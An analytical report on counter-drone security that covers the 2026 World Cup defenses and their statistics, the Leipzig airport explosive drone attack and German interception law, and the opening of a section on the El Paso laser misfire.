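The FAA issued nearly 250 temporary flight restrictions for stadiums, fan festivals, team hotels and training sites, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Trump's Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Celebrates Successful Counter-Drone Efforts* (2026). On match days, the restricted zone around a stadium extended three nautical miles (5.6 km) out and 3,000 feet up, as Reuters reported in *US agencies have seized more than 700 drones near World Cup sites* (2026). The zone around a fan festival extended one nautical mile out and 1,000 feet up. Pilots who broke the rules could lose their drones, be fined up to $100,000 and face criminal charges.

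Route Fifty's *How the World Cup became a 'forcing function' for drone security* (2026) reports that organizers put few drones on the "whitelist" of aircraft that guards could ignore. This made the guards' work easier, because almost any drone inside the zone was breaking the law. But each stadium zone covered about 97 square kilometers, and people with ordinary reasons to fly there had to stop. In a comment on McNabb's *After 700 Drone Seizures, What Did the FIFA World Cup Really Prove?* (2026), a reader near Dallas complained that some restrictions covered sites that never hosted a game or practice, and that pilots had nobody to call for permission. One complaint is weak evidence of a wider problem, but a staffed phone line would be a cheap remedy.

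Congress had set aside $500 million for counter-drone grants, and the first $250 million went to the World Cup hosts. That is about $3.2 million per match, although the equipment will outlast the tournament. Another $625 million paid for general host city security, according to the House Homeland Security Committee's *The Road to Victory* (2026). The hosts received the counter-drone money unusually fast, 25 days after applications closed. They then had only months to choose products, and a DHS official described them as "bombarded with vendors," according to *Playbook or Rental?*, an analysis by the Washington research institute CSIS. The grant does not cover upkeep after September 2028.

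Sixty state and local officers, or five or six per city, completed the FBI's two-week course and took an oath as temporary federal officers. Local police had no usable counter-drone powers of their own when the tournament began, so these officers relied on federal authority and could use it only under federal supervision. New York's police worked with federal partners throughout the tournament. They announced their first independent operation for the US Open tennis tournament in late August, and their commissioner called it the first by any state or local agency (Kost, 2026, *NYPD says it will shoot down unauthorized drones over US Open*). The World Cup therefore tested federal powers with local help, and it is weak evidence of how a sheriff's office would manage alone.

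The FBI commanded the drone defenses in Los Angeles, Miami and New York, while DHS agencies ran them in the other eight cities. The military's Northern Command coordinated the Pentagon's contribution. At a planning exercise in January, one of its admirals said the aim was to avoid agencies "looking around the room" for a decision-maker in a crisis. DHS warned in May that separately bought systems could interfere with each other and leave gaps in coverage. Officials have reported no such failures, but confusion over who was in charge would do little harm if the intruder was a hobbyist.

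### What ninety seconds allows

Officials told CSIS that they had roughly 90 seconds to decide how to respond after detecting a drone. In that time, a drone at 20 meters per second (45 mph, the top of the normal speed range for small drones) covers 1.8 km, and a fast racing model at 40 meters per second covers 3.6 km. Sensors must therefore detect these drones at least those distances away to give the team 90 seconds.

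| Flight | At 20 m/s | At 40 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| From the edge of a stadium zone (5.6 km) | 4 min 38 s | 2 min 19 s |
| From the edge of a fan festival zone (1.85 km) | 93 s | 46 s |
| From a street 500 m away | 25 s | 12.5 s |

The stadium zones were wide enough for the 90-second window at either speed if sensors detected the drone near the edge. The fan festival zones were barely wide enough at the lower speed. If sensors took 31 seconds to detect a drone, the median for the DHS test radar with a clear view, they would need that clear view from 2.4 km away for the slower drone and 4.8 km for the faster one.

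However large the restricted airspace around a stadium, a team has less than 90 seconds to respond when a pilot launches a drone from a nearby street. The host cities therefore stationed ground intercept teams of federal and local officers around the venues to find pilots quickly. Cathy Lanier, the National Football League's security chief, told the Police Executive Research Forum that the league's detection system has been effective only because similar teams work at its games.

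Defenders also have to consider where a disabled drone will land. Without air resistance, a drone that loses power 100 meters up would take about 4.5 seconds to reach the ground. In that time it could travel forward up to 90 meters if it was flying at 20 meters per second, or 180 meters at 40. A drone destroyed just before it reaches the stands could therefore fall on the crowd.

According to CSIS, the danger of debris gave host cities a strong reason to capture drones intact. This danger was evident in New York on 30 June, when one of the police department's own drones malfunctioned and fell near the official fan zone in Brooklyn. Its battery caught fire on the pavement (sUAS News, *Drone as first responder?*, 2026).

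### Taking over the controls

Protocol takeover was among the most widely used methods at the tournament. DroneDJ's *How police quietly took control of rogue World Cup drones* (2026) reports that more than 20 public safety agencies used EnforceAir, a takeover system made by D-Fend Solutions. CSIS describes a similar product from Sentrycs.

The equipment first detects the radio signals between a drone and its controller and compares them with a library of known models. If it finds a match, it transmits commands in the same format as the drone's own controller. The defenders then take control and fly the drone to a landing place they have chosen in advance. It lands under power, so nothing falls on the crowd, and investigators get an undamaged aircraft. If the cargo might be dangerous, the defenders can land the drone away from people.

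The transmission should interfere little with phones and emergency radios, because it is meant for one drone and does not have to overpower other signals. D-Fend Solutions' *The Unseen D-Fender* says that the company's equipment worked at the World Cup without disrupting sensitive communications. The company has an interest in saying so, but its explanation is technically sound.

Takeover works only on drones whose signals the equipment can imitate. Sentrycs says its product can take over "supported" drones, which may exclude home-built aircraft and models whose makers have recently changed their software. Takeover fails completely on drones without a radio control link, such as those controlled through a fiber-optic cable or flying a preset route with the radio off. Hobbyists mostly fly popular models that suppliers know well, so the World Cup was about the easiest test takeover equipment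 could have had.

### Jamming the controls

Kansas City's police had radio guns that could disrupt a drone's signals and force it to land, according to Axios' *How law enforcement is stopping drones at the World Cup* (2026). Such a jammer works when its noise is strong enough at the drone's receiver to mask the pilot's commands.

Radio signals weaken with the square of the distance in open air. If the jammer and the controller transmit at equal strength and the jammer is half as far from the drone, the jammer's signal arrives four times as strong. Jamming therefore gets easier as a drone flies toward the stadium and away from its pilot.

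A jammed drone usually keeps its motors running. It may hover, land where it is or fly back to its takeoff point, depending on how the manufacturer or pilot set it up. A return flight is the best result for the defenders, since it takes the drone away from the crowd and may lead officers to the pilot. A landing can be dangerous if the drone is over the stands. The defenders cannot choose among these outcomes, which is the main disadvantage of jamming compared with takeover.

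Many consumer drones share frequencies with Wi-Fi and Bluetooth, so jamming them can also disconnect ticket scanners, wireless cameras and phones using the stadium's Wi-Fi. Mobile phone calls and police radio normally use other frequencies, so a narrow, well-aimed jammer should not affect them, but a powerful or poorly filtered one may. D-Fend, which sells an alternative to jamming, warns that high-powered jamming can disrupt airport navigation, police frequencies and emergency medical communications. CSIS likewise warns that one agency's jammer could interfere with another's emergency radio network.

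Control jamming has no effect on commands sent through a cable, or on a drone that needs no commands.

### Jamming and faking satellite navigation

Navigation satellites orbit about 20,000 km above the Earth, so their signals are extremely weak when they arrive. A small amount of noise on the same frequencies can drown them out. A drone that loses satellite positioning can no longer hold its position accurately or find its way home, so it may drift with the wind. Its pilot can often still steer it by video.

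Some defenders jam navigation and the control link together, so the drone can't receive its pilot's commands or determine its position. It may then descend or drift until its battery runs low, and both are unsafe over a packed stadium.

Navigation jamming also affects other people's receivers, so phones, ambulances and aircraft can lose track of their position. Some mobile and emergency radio networks use satellite signals to keep their transmitters synchronized. They usually have backup clocks, so a few seconds of jamming should do little harm, but longer jamming could degrade the service.

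Unlike control jamming, this method can stop a drone on a preset route if the drone depends on satellites to follow it. It is much less useful against a fiber-optic drone, whose pilot can still steer by video, or a drone that navigates by camera.

**Navigation spoofing** replaces the real satellite signals with false ones, so that the drone calculates the wrong position. If a spoofer makes a hovering drone's position appear to move 50 meters north, the drone flies 50 meters south to compensate. Defenders can steer the drone away from a crowd by changing the false position gradually, without interfering with its control link.

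A spoofed drone stays in powered flight, so it does not fall unless it hits something. But steering it this way is imprecise, because the defenders need to know its true position and how it will react. A pilot watching the video may also notice the drift and correct for it. Spoofing does not work on a drone that navigates without satellites, and a receiver that checks its position against other sensors may reject the false signal.

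Spoofing endangers bystanders more than jamming does, because a jammed receiver usually shows an error, while a spoofed one may show the wrong location without warning. A phone might send an ambulance down the wrong street, and a helicopter pilot near a stadium could get a false position. False timing signals can also disrupt radio networks. These are good reasons to keep spoofing away from cities, and CSIS lists no spoofing equipment among the systems the host cities fielded.

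### Catching a drone in a net

CSIS identifies only one kinetic interceptor among the systems chosen for the tournament, a Fortem drone that fires a tethered net. If the net catches an intruding drone, the interceptor tows it away intact. This method does not disrupt phones or emergency radios, although the interceptor's own radio link could cause some interference.

A net also works on drones that have no control link, because it tangles their rotors. The team still has to find such a drone with radar, cameras or microphones, and the interceptor has to reach it in time.

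Suppose sensors detect a drone 1.8 km from a stadium, flying toward it at 20 meters per second. The team takes 45 seconds to decide and launch an interceptor, and by then the drone is 900 meters away. If the interceptor flies toward the drone at 30 meters per second, they meet 18 seconds later, about 540 meters from the stadium. A drone flying at 40 meters per second would reach the stadium just as the interceptor took off.

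A net can miss, and there may be no time for a second attempt. The intruding drone could also be too heavy for the interceptor to tow, or the tether could break over a street. Each interceptor handles one target at a time, so several drones arriving together would require several interceptors. Still, a net seems the best option the host cities had against a single slow drone that does not respond to radio methods.

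### What "seized" and "mitigated" counted

The FBI had detected nearly 1,600 drones by 15 July, four days before the final, according to Police1's *FBI agents seized more than 700 illegal drones during World Cup*. FBI Director Kash Patel later said "we took down over 700 drones," but at least some of these were taken from people on the ground rather than brought down in flight. Other officials described the drones as seized, and one FBI agent said teams were "seizing them from operators."

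Earlier figures confirm that seizing a drone was different from mitigating one. The DHS figures below come from AVweb's *World Cup Drone Violations Draw Federal Response*, and the Kansas City figures from Small Wars Journal's *Counter-UAS Operations at the World Cup* (2026). The national figures for early July come from DroneDJ's *1,100 drones challenge FIFA World Cup security, 500 already seized*.

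| Count | Detected | Mitigated | Seized |
|---|---|---|---|
| DHS, eight cities, 11–16 June | 145 | 55 | 39 |
| FBI, Kansas City, to 18 June | 22 | not given | 16 |
| White House task force and FBI, early July | 1,139 | over 300 | over 500 |
| FBI, mid-July | nearly 1,600 | not given | over 700 |

In the DHS count, teams mitigated more drones than they seized, so at least 16 drones were mitigated but never seized. By early July, the national totals showed more seizures than mitigations, so at least about 200 drones must have been seized without being mitigated. Adding mitigations and seizures would count some drones twice.

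"Mitigated" is also vague. Andrew Giuliani, who ran the White House task force for the tournament, said teams had dealt with more than 300 drones "without using force," but officials did not disclose how. DroneDJ suggests they used electronic methods, which is plausible given how many agencies had takeover equipment, but some pilots may have landed because an officer asked them to.

Even so, teams seem to have intervened far more often than in the past. At the 70 events the Justice Department described in 2022, teams tried to stop about 5% of the drones they detected. In the first days of the World Cup, DHS teams mitigated 38%. Better equipment probably explains part of the increase, and the policy of treating every unauthorized drone as a potential threat may also have contributed.

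About 900 of the drones detected by mid-July were not seized. Officials may have stopped some and let others fly home, and some detections may have been repeat flights by the same drone. Less is known about these drones than about the seized ones, because investigators could not examine them.

The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of Texas announced complaints against four people in the Houston area in *Four charged for violating national defense airspace during FIFA fan festival*. AVweb reports a charge against a man in North Texas, and FOX 4's *Man charged with flying drone over Dallas Stadium during World Cup* covers another. In Kansas City, officers had issued at least five federal criminal citations by 18 June. According to SmarterArticles, a September report by the police forum PERF said that nobody had been charged with a crime over the use of the seized drones, which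 is wrong.

In the cases made public so far, prosecutors have alleged unlawful flying but no planned attack. One of the Houston defendants allegedly flew an unregistered drone for two minutes, to just over 200 feet, without a license and without checking for flight restrictions, according to a CNN report carried by KRDO. Most pilots whose drones were confiscated have apparently not been charged. Prosecutors may still charge more of them, but losing a drone worth several hundred dollars is probably enough to teach a careless owner the rules.

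### What zero weapons in 700 can establish

If a fixed share *p* of the drones around the venues carried weapons, and the 700 seized drones were a random sample of all the drones there, the chance of finding no weapons among the 700 would be (1 − *p*)⁷⁰⁰. That chance falls to 5% when *p* is 0.43%, or about one drone in 234. Under these assumptions, the true share would be below about 0.4%, with 95% confidence.

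A limit of 0.43% still allows for almost seven armed drones among 1,600, and seven would have been a disaster. The sample is too small to rule out an event that rare.

The random-sample assumption is also doubtful, because officers most easily seize popular drones from nearby pilots who do not hide. If five armed drones had flown, each with the same 44% chance of seizure as the rest, the chance that officers seized none of them would be only about 6%. If the armed drones were harder to catch and had a 5% chance each, that figure would be 77%, and the 700 harmless drones would be almost no evidence about the armed ones.

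Detection systems can miss even drones directly overhead. The University of Tennessee's police chief told PERF that software at the university's stadium failed to detect a drone hovering over the 40-yard line during a sold-out concert in 2026, and noted that the drone could have carried a grenade.

No attack occurred in 39 days at venues that an attacker seeking attention might well choose. This is better evidence than the lack of weapons among the seized drones, because nobody could have hidden an attack. Someone may still have sent a drone only to scout. A hacking group linked to Iran claimed to have broken into the FBI's counter-drone feeds, but a cybersecurity company found that the group's evidence was marketing footage from 2024.

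The tournament also did not test the defenses against several hostile drones at once. In October 2025, agencies in Grand Forks, North Dakota, held a three-hour exercise on a hypothetical attack by a swarm of small drones carrying explosives. Unmanned Airspace's *Simulated drone swarm attack reveals gaps in C-UAS detection and mitigation* reports the conclusion that a coordinated attack could overwhelm local, state and federal responders. Such an exercise exposes gaps in planning better than it measures equipment, but hobbyists also tested planning and command less than other parts of the World Cup defense.

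### Football games, New York and the police forum's warning

According to PERF's September report, *A Clear and Present Danger*, the National Football League recorded about 2,800 drone incursions around its stadiums in the 2025 season, and New York police reported about 23,000 illicit flights a month.

The football figure has hardly changed since 2023, when the league counted 2,845 incursions. It is often presented as a steep rise because stadiums logged only about a dozen in 2017. According to SmarterArticles, every stadium in the league has been required to have detection technology since 2021, and much of the earlier increase may reflect better detection. The flat trend does not show that the danger has stopped growing, since the total would barely change if ten of the pilots were planning attacks.

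New York's number is an even weaker measure of danger. The city bans most drone takeoffs and landings without a permit, so a resident who flies a drone from a roof to film a sunset is normally breaking the law. According to PERF's account in May, the figure covers June and July 2025, when more people are likely to fly drones than in winter, so multiplying it by twelve would probably overstate the annual total.

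SmarterArticles argues that the New York count mainly reflects the gap between a near-total ban and how people use cheap camera drones. This seems right, since the FBI estimates that 99.5% of the pilots it encounters are careless, and nearly all of New York's World Cup seizures were ordinary hobby drones.

PERF's executive director, Chuck Wexler, draws a different lesson. He wrote in the report that a country can face a serious threat before anyone has attacked it, and he warned against repeating the failure of imagination that preceded the September 11 attacks. PERF had already published what it called a wake-up call about malicious drones in 2020. In PERF (2025), Wexler wrote that an attack involving drones was likely "in the near future," and in May 2026 he called one "only a matter of time." These predictions are hard to judge because, without a date, they can't be proved wrong.

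Wexler's warning depends little on the counts, though. He has visited Ukraine and worries about drones that steer themselves or use fiber-optic cables. The wars and the known plots, including the alleged plan to attack the White House fight that June, are better evidence for his concern than thousands of hobbyists. Motorola Solutions, which sells equipment to police, supported the series that includes PERF's report. That is a reason to check the report's recommendations, but most of those in the May account are inexpensive, such as naming one person to coordinate drone defense and recording incidents in a standard way.

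Careless pilots still matter because each one takes up time that officers would need for a hostile drone. They are also the easiest to deter. McNabb suggests putting warnings in ticket confirmations, hotel check-ins and flight-planning apps. These would not stop every flight, since hundreds of pilots flew even after federal agencies had spent months telling them to leave their drones at home. But if better warnings had prevented half of the 1,600 detected flights, the teams would have had 800 fewer drones to investigate with the same number of sensors.

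## The Leipzig airport drone and European interception law

Sixteen days after the World Cup final, a drone carrying explosives reached a Ukrainian cargo plane parked at Leipzig/Halle Airport without being detected by any sensor. The explosives did not go off, and officials reported no injuries. The airport is a freight hub for DHL, and the Ukrainian carrier Antonov Airlines flies military supplies from it. Unlike the hobbyists around the World Cup stadiums, whoever flew this drone had armed it and picked a target. On 1 September 2026 the German government blamed Russia.

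### What happened on the night of 4 August

Saxony's chief prosecutors, the Generalstaatsanwaltschaft Dresden (2026), reported that an airport employee found the drone during the night in the secure cargo area near the southern runway. A federal police bomb squad examined it with a robot and removed the detonator. Because the runway was closed, a cargo plane about to land had to climb away, and it then hit what prosecutors presumed was a second unknown object. The plane landed in Hanover with slight damage. Großwald's *Germany's Federal Prosecutor General Takes the Leipzig Drone Case* adds that flights stopped at about 00:05 and that almost twenty DHL planes had to land elsewhere.

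On 6 August the Federal Prosecutor General, who handles cases that affect national security, took over the investigation. The office said there was enough evidence that somebody had meant to cause an explosion, but did not name a suspect or a state.

Most of the other details came from unnamed security sources who spoke to German media. ComplexDiscovery's *Germany names Russia for the Leipzig drone* separates these sources' claims from the other information and shows how much the claims changed within a month.

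| Question | Official statements | Unnamed sources |
|---|---|---|
| When did the drone arrive? | On the evening of 4 August | At about 7:30 p.m., when it hit the plane's wing |
| What did it carry? | Professional explosive and a detonator | 600 or 800 grams of Semtex, a military explosive |
| What did the other plane hit? | Presumably a second drone | Not a bird (25 August), then probably a bird (1 September) |
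| Whose DNA was on the drone? | No comment | Someone linked to a 2024 fire at the airport (10 August), no link to that fire (11 August), an identifiable person (1 September) |
| Was there another drone? | No confirmation | Parts of one lay in a field west of the airport on 14 August, with a possible explosive nearby |

Mistakes in such reports can persist after they are contradicted. The tabloid Bild reported the DNA link to the 2024 fire, and the broadcasters NDR and WDR and the newspaper Süddeutsche Zeitung contradicted it a day later. Nine days after that, the Green party motion *Deutschland umgehend besser gegen Drohnen sichern* in the German parliament still presented the link as fact (von Notz, Mihalic and colleagues, 2026).

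The collision is also unclear, and accounts differ even on whether it damaged the plane's nose or its tail. If the plane hit a bird rather than a drone, there is public evidence of only two drones, and the one the media call the third is actually the second. Federal investigators think the attackers may have used other drones that nobody has found.

The most important uncertainty is when the drone arrived. *Explosive drone at Leipzig airport* (Ripper, 2026) cites a report in the weekly Die Zeit that camera footage shows the drone hitting the wing at about 7:30 p.m. and falling to the ground. A bus driver noticed it four hours later and stepped on it. In Großwald's version, the driver kicked down a drone that was hovering low between two planes. Small drones can rarely fly for more than 40 minutes, so a drone that fell at 7:30 p.m. could not still have been hovering near midnight. Either one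 account is wrong or the driver found a different drone.

It is also unclear how bad an explosion would have been. The Greens' motion says there are usually fuel tanks under the part of the wing that the drone hit. *Armed drone found at Leipzig Airport*, an analysis by the Warsaw research institute OSW, and a confidential police document both say the plane was carrying ammunition. But the interior ministry and the airport say the Ukrainian planes were empty.

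### Germany blames Russia

Interior Minister Alexander Dobrindt and Foreign Minister Johann Wadephul accused Russia four weeks after the attack. According to Associated Press' *Germany blames Russia for last month's attempted drone attack at Leipzig airport* (2026), Dobrindt said police work, the pattern of the attack and intelligence together proved that Russia was responsible. The ministers said they recognized the drone's configuration, components, explosives and detonator from other Russian operations and from the war in Ukraine. They said "low-level" agents carried out the attack for Russian state bodies, which they did not name.

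The technical resemblance is the weakest part of this case. Thousands of drones crash in Ukraine every month, so people outside the Russian state have had many chances to study or reuse their parts. The pattern of incidents is somewhat stronger evidence. In July 2024 a parcel containing an incendiary device caught fire at the same airport, and only a delay to the DHL plane kept it from igniting in the air. Prosecutors in Lithuania, where the suspected senders are on trial, say Russians linked to military intelligence organized the parcel attacks.

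Evidence about individual suspects emerged a day after the announcement, again from unnamed sources. The Insider's *German investigators identify Russian and Belarusian suspects in Leipzig airport drone attack* (2026) describes two men. One, born in Russia and traveling on a Latvian passport, is said to have organized the logistics and instructed others. He flew into Berlin in late July and left Germany two days before the attack. The other, born in Belarus, has a Russian passport and entered on an Italian tourist visa. Investigators reportedly matched his DNA to traces on the explosive's container and on an antenna near the airport, after finding the same profile in Lithuanian and Finnish databases.

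DNA can connect a man to the device, but it cannot show who was paying him. The claim about who paid him depends on intelligence that the government has not published. Security officials told the broadcaster ARD that they could not release everything while the network behind the attack was still active. That explanation is reasonable, but outsiders still cannot check the most important part of the accusation.

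Russia denies any involvement. Its foreign ministry spokeswoman, Maria Zakharova, called the accusation a contrived pretext for raising tensions, and President Vladimir Putin said, without offering evidence, that "the proof has been planted." If the DNA reports are right, anyone who planted the proof would have needed biological traces from a particular man with a Russian passport. Russian responsibility seems likely, given the target, the earlier fire and the reported suspects, but no court has tested the case.

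Patrick Heinemann, a German lawyer cited by ComplexDiscovery, argues that diplomatic steps and sanctions do not require that level of proof, only a sufficient probability. Germany ordered the Russian consulate in Bonn to close, began ending the lease of a Russian cultural center in Berlin and tightened entry checks on Russians. It also proposed adding more Russians to EU sanctions lists, according to *Germany blames Russia for attempted airport drone attack* (Burke and Ford, 2026).

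Prosecutors had announced no arrest by 2 September, and investigators doubt that the two men can be brought to trial if they stay outside Europe. Ten days later the investigation was continuing, and Euronews' *Drone attack on Leipzig* (2026) reported that one suspect had a link to the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service.

### Why nobody could have known who sent it

If an officer had spotted the drone a minute before it reached the plane, a good camera might have shown that something was attached to it, but not who had sent it. People working for a foreign state can fly the same models as a private group, and a state that wants to hide its role has good reason to have them do so.

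If the Leipzig pilot was a recruit who did not know whom he was working for, catching him might not have revealed who ordered the attack. On 18 August a court in Stuttgart ruled on three Ukrainian men who had sent parcels containing GPS trackers from Germany toward Ukraine. The judges found that a Russian state body was behind the shipments and wanted to scout targets and routes for sabotage. They convicted one man, who had taken the job for money through an intermediary, and acquitted the other two, who were unpaid and did not know who was behind the job.

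Who sent a drone hardly matters when deciding whether to stop it, because a bomb is just as dangerous whoever sent it. The sender matters more afterward, because arresting a private group may end the threat, whereas a state can recruit new people and supply another drone. A cautious airport would therefore have to assume that a state sent the drone until investigators could rule it out, which at Leipzig would have meant weeks of extra protection.

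Laws that divide responsibility by type of attacker are hard to apply in these circumstances. heise online's *Federal government* described a plan under which German police would handle most drones and the armed forces would handle military ones. The Leipzig drone reportedly carried a military explosive, but its pilot was probably a civilian, and it was flying over a civilian airport. A law based only on how dangerous a drone appears is easier to apply in the time available.

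### Airport closures in 2025

German lawmakers had begun changing the rules before the attack, mainly because of drone sightings at airports. In September 2025, Copenhagen Airport closed for nearly four hours after reports of drones, and Oslo's airport closed the same night. Munich stopped flights in early October, and Brussels in November. DW's *Can Germany defend itself against drone attacks?* (2026) reports that the Munich closure lasted several hours and stranded many passengers. It also reports that Germany's Federal Criminal Police Office recorded more than 1,000 suspicious drone flights in 2025.

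Reports of flying objects at German airports kept rising in 2026. The Greens' motion cites 166 in the first half of the year, up 64% on the same period of 2025. OSW gives a lower figure, 145, from Germany's air traffic controllers. Leipzig/Halle accounted for 18 of those, or about one every ten days, so drones were already a problem there before August.

As at Gatwick, a sighting does not prove that there was a drone, let alone who flew it. The left-wing daily junge Welt complained that lawmakers had used a panic about drones to justify the new law, although nobody had traced any of the October 2025 sightings to a foreign state. In its explanation of the bill, the government said only that it could not rule out flights on behalf of foreign states. The Leipzig case makes the government's concern look more reasonable, but it does not show that the earlier sightings were Russian drones.

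### Police first, and soldiers only in a catastrophe

Each of Germany's 16 states has its own police force, which is normally responsible for suspicious drones flying in that state. The federal police are responsible at large airports and on the railways. The armed forces, the Bundeswehr, protect their own bases.

Germany's constitution tightly limits what soldiers may do inside the country in peacetime. One exception allows them to help the police after a natural disaster or an especially serious accident. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, parliament relied on this exception to pass a law letting the air force shoot down a hijacked passenger plane. The Federal Constitutional Court struck down that law in February 2006.

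The court had two objections. First, if the state killed the passengers and crew to save people on the ground, it would be treating them as mere objects, which violates their human dignity and their right to life. Second, the disaster exception did not allow soldiers to use military weapons at all.

The objection about passengers does not apply to a drone, because nobody is aboard. The court said in the same ruling that human dignity did not prevent the state from shooting down an unmanned aircraft. Wreckage could still kill people below, but police also have to weigh that danger. The full court relaxed the other objection in 2012, when it allowed military weapons in exceptional situations of catastrophic scale.

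Parliament used this opening to amend the Aviation Security Act on 26 February 2026. Until then, soldiers helping the police could not use jammers or weapons against a drone. The defense and interior ministers also had to agree before the Bundeswehr could help prevent a disaster in one state, according to the Bundestag's *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Innenausschusses* (2026), the committee's report on the bill. *Germany expands military powers to fight drones* (Wacket and Knolle, 2026) reports that the defense ministry can now order such an operation itself, and that soldiers may jam or shoot down a drone when civilian authorities ask for help.

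The conditions are still strict. Clasmann and Schmitt-Roschmann report in *Germany backs military role in domestic drone defence* that the draft allowed force only if the drone appeared to threaten human life or critical infrastructure and nothing else could avert the danger. The Bundesrat's *Zweites Gesetz zur Änderung des Luftsicherheitsgesetzes* (2026) records that parliament passed the government's bill unchanged.

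The two parties that voted against the bill had nearly opposite reasons. The Left party argued that the bill went too far, because the constitution allows military force only when police methods cannot control a catastrophe. It also predicted that police forces would buy too little equipment of their own and come to depend on the air force. The Greens complained that the bill changed almost nothing and left the federal government, the states and the Bundeswehr free to blame each other.

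The Left's prediction about equipment matters because soldiers are a poor substitute for a police team already at the site. Defenders may have only a minute or two after detecting a drone, which is hardly enough time for the police to request help and the ministry to approve it. The amendment is more useful when there is time to prepare, such as before a summit or after a specific warning.

### Would wider powers have helped at Leipzig?

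The Leipzig drone could not have been shot down, regardless of what the law allowed, because nobody knew it was there. The Greens' motion cites a news report that the airport's sensors did not detect it. Nico Lange, a security expert, told DW that Germany lacks the sensor networks to spot every type of drone, especially those that fly low and slowly.

Confusion over responsibility does not explain the failure either. Leipzig/Halle is a large airport, so the federal police were already in charge of drones there. If the drone was launched outside the airport, in the state police's area, divided command could have slowed a search for the pilot, but no search took place that evening.

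Detection would have been valuable even if the police could not have stopped the drone. If the footage is reliable, the device lay near parked planes for about four hours while the airport kept operating. An alarm at 7:30 p.m. would have let staff clear the area and given police a chance to find the pilot before he left. The antenna suggests the drone had a radio control link, which a suitable receiver might have detected. According to the Greens' motion, several witnesses noticed an explosion around the same time in an abandoned village beside the airport. Prompt calls to the police might have raised the alarm without new equipment.

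The Greens want to make the federal police responsible for drone defense everywhere, with the states helping in clearly defined cases. They point out that the constitution gives the federal parliament power over air traffic, and that the Constitutional Court has interpreted that power to include dangers arising from air traffic. A single command would probably help with drones that cross from a city into an airport. It would also be a major change in a country where the states guard their control of the police. The Greens accuse the interior ministry of avoiding a dispute with Bavaria and other large states.

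Another proposal would give the owners of power stations and similar sites legal authority to detect and stop drones, and in February the Bundestag asked the government to examine it. It is unclear how far an owner's ordinary property rights extend into the air above a site. The far-right AfD, which supported the idea, warned that owners might make mistakes and that standards would vary between sites. As in the United States, these objections are much weaker for detection alone, the capability that Leipzig lacked.

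### British powers and the EU's plans

Ryan explains that under the Air Traffic Management and Unmanned Aircraft Act 2021, British police can stop and search people, order a pilot to land, and inspect or seize a drone. These powers depend on finding the person or the aircraft, so they suit a hobbyist in a park. The Act also made it easier for senior officers to authorize otherwise unlawful interference with a drone. British law therefore relies on a senior officer's approval, whereas the American law relies mainly on the operator's training and judgment.

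The armed forces have found this system too slow for their own bases. The Ministry of Defence counted 266 drone incidents near British military sites in 2025, up from 126 the year before. In February 2026 it asked Parliament, through the Armed Forces Bill, for power to stop drones there without waiting for the police. The proposal also covers machines on land and at sea, which the 2021 Act does not. Ryan would prefer one code that sets out who may detect, disrupt or destroy a drone in each kind of place. A single code would be clearer for the people who have to act, but British airports would still need detection equipment to use it.

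Britain's Remote ID rules, which also require drones to transmit an identifying signal, took effect for several classes of new drone in January 2026 and will cover most drones with cameras from 2028. The German Greens want a similar signal from every legally bought drone and a national network of receivers. An attacker would presumably not transmit one, so the main benefit would again be that drones without a signal are easier to notice.

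The European Union sets safety rules for drones and for the airspace they use, but national security remains the responsibility of each member state, so the EU cannot authorize a German officer to shoot down a drone. The European Commission's 2026 action plan therefore relies mainly on coordination, funding and common standards. These measures could still help, since investigators reportedly found matches for one Leipzig suspect's DNA in the databases of two other countries.

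The best-known European proposal is the "drone wall," a network of sensors and interceptors that the Commission promoted after Russian drones entered Poland in September 2025. Governments disagreed about who should control and pay for it, and the project has made little visible progress. Even a finished wall on the eastern border would probably not have stopped the Leipzig attack, because the drone almost certainly took off inside Germany. One suspect reportedly arrived through Berlin's airport and the other on a tourist visa.

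### What Germany changed after the attack

The quickest change was to staffing. The federal police had set up a special drone unit in December 2025, with 130 posts planned at four locations. After the attack, Dobrindt raised this to 300 posts at eight locations. Most of the increase goes to the additional locations, since the average per location rises only from about 33 posts to 38. Keeping one person on duty around the clock takes nearly five people working 35 hours a week each, so each location could have seven or eight people on duty at a time.

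Equipment is taking longer. Eight large airports, including Leipzig/Halle, are due to get counter-drone systems first, but OSW reported in August that only Frankfurt's was complete. The interior ministry promised that all eight would have mobile equipment by the end of 2026. Manuel Atug, of an independent group that studies critical infrastructure, told DW that the systems announced so far were closer to detection systems and had not intercepted any drones. His criticism of the announcements is fair, but detection should come first after an attack that the sensors missed.

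DW's *Germany massively expands federal police powers* (2026) reported in July that the Bundestag had approved broader powers for the federal police, including for drone defense, but in August the law was still awaiting another vote. On 12 August the cabinet also approved a reform that would let the intelligence services take active measures against sabotage, though parliament still had to agree. If the reform allows the services to disrupt a network before anyone launches a drone, it could do more against an attack like the one at Leipzig than new powers to shoot down drones.

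Some politicians wanted the Bundeswehr to guard civilian airports as well. The defense ministry objected that soldiers already have tens of thousands of kilometers of their own fences to protect, and that promising round-the-clock cover elsewhere would create a false sense of security. Its caution is understandable, because soldiers have already fired at drones over a German base without success.

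## The El Paso laser and the risks of automated defense

In February 2026, American border officers near El Paso, Texas, fired a military laser at what they thought was a Mexican drug cartel's drone but was reportedly a party balloon. The FAA announced a ten-day closure of the city's airspace, then lifted it within hours. Two weeks later, soldiers on the same border used a laser to shoot down a drone that belonged to the border officers' own agency. Neither mistake injured anyone, and people chose to fire both times. But software already does much of the work of finding and hitting drones, and mistakes like these would matter more if it also chose the targets.

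### Seven hours without flights

The laser belonged to the Army. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth agreed in January to lend it to the Department of Homeland Security, an official told Fox News. Officers from Customs and Border Protection (CBP), the department's border agency, were operating it near Fort Bliss, an Army base beside El Paso's airport, when they hit the balloon.

The FAA had not finished assessing whether the weapon endangered aircraft. *Airspace Closure Over Laser Weapon Use A Glaring Example* (Altman, 2026) cites a New York Times report that the FAA had warned the Pentagon it would have to close nearby airspace if it did not get enough time and information for its review. The FAA and the Pentagon planned to meet about the laser later that month, according to The Texas Tribune.

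The closure began at 11:30 p.m. on Tuesday 10 February and ended shortly before 7 a.m., according to The Intercept's *Officials Dispute Trump Explanation of El Paso Airspace Closure* (2026). Airlines canceled seven arrivals and seven departures, and medical evacuation flights had to divert to Las Cruces, New Mexico, about 45 miles away. Those diversions, caused by the closure rather than the laser, were probably the most dangerous result of the episode. El Paso's mayor, Renard Johnson, complained that the FAA had consulted neither the city nor its hospitals.

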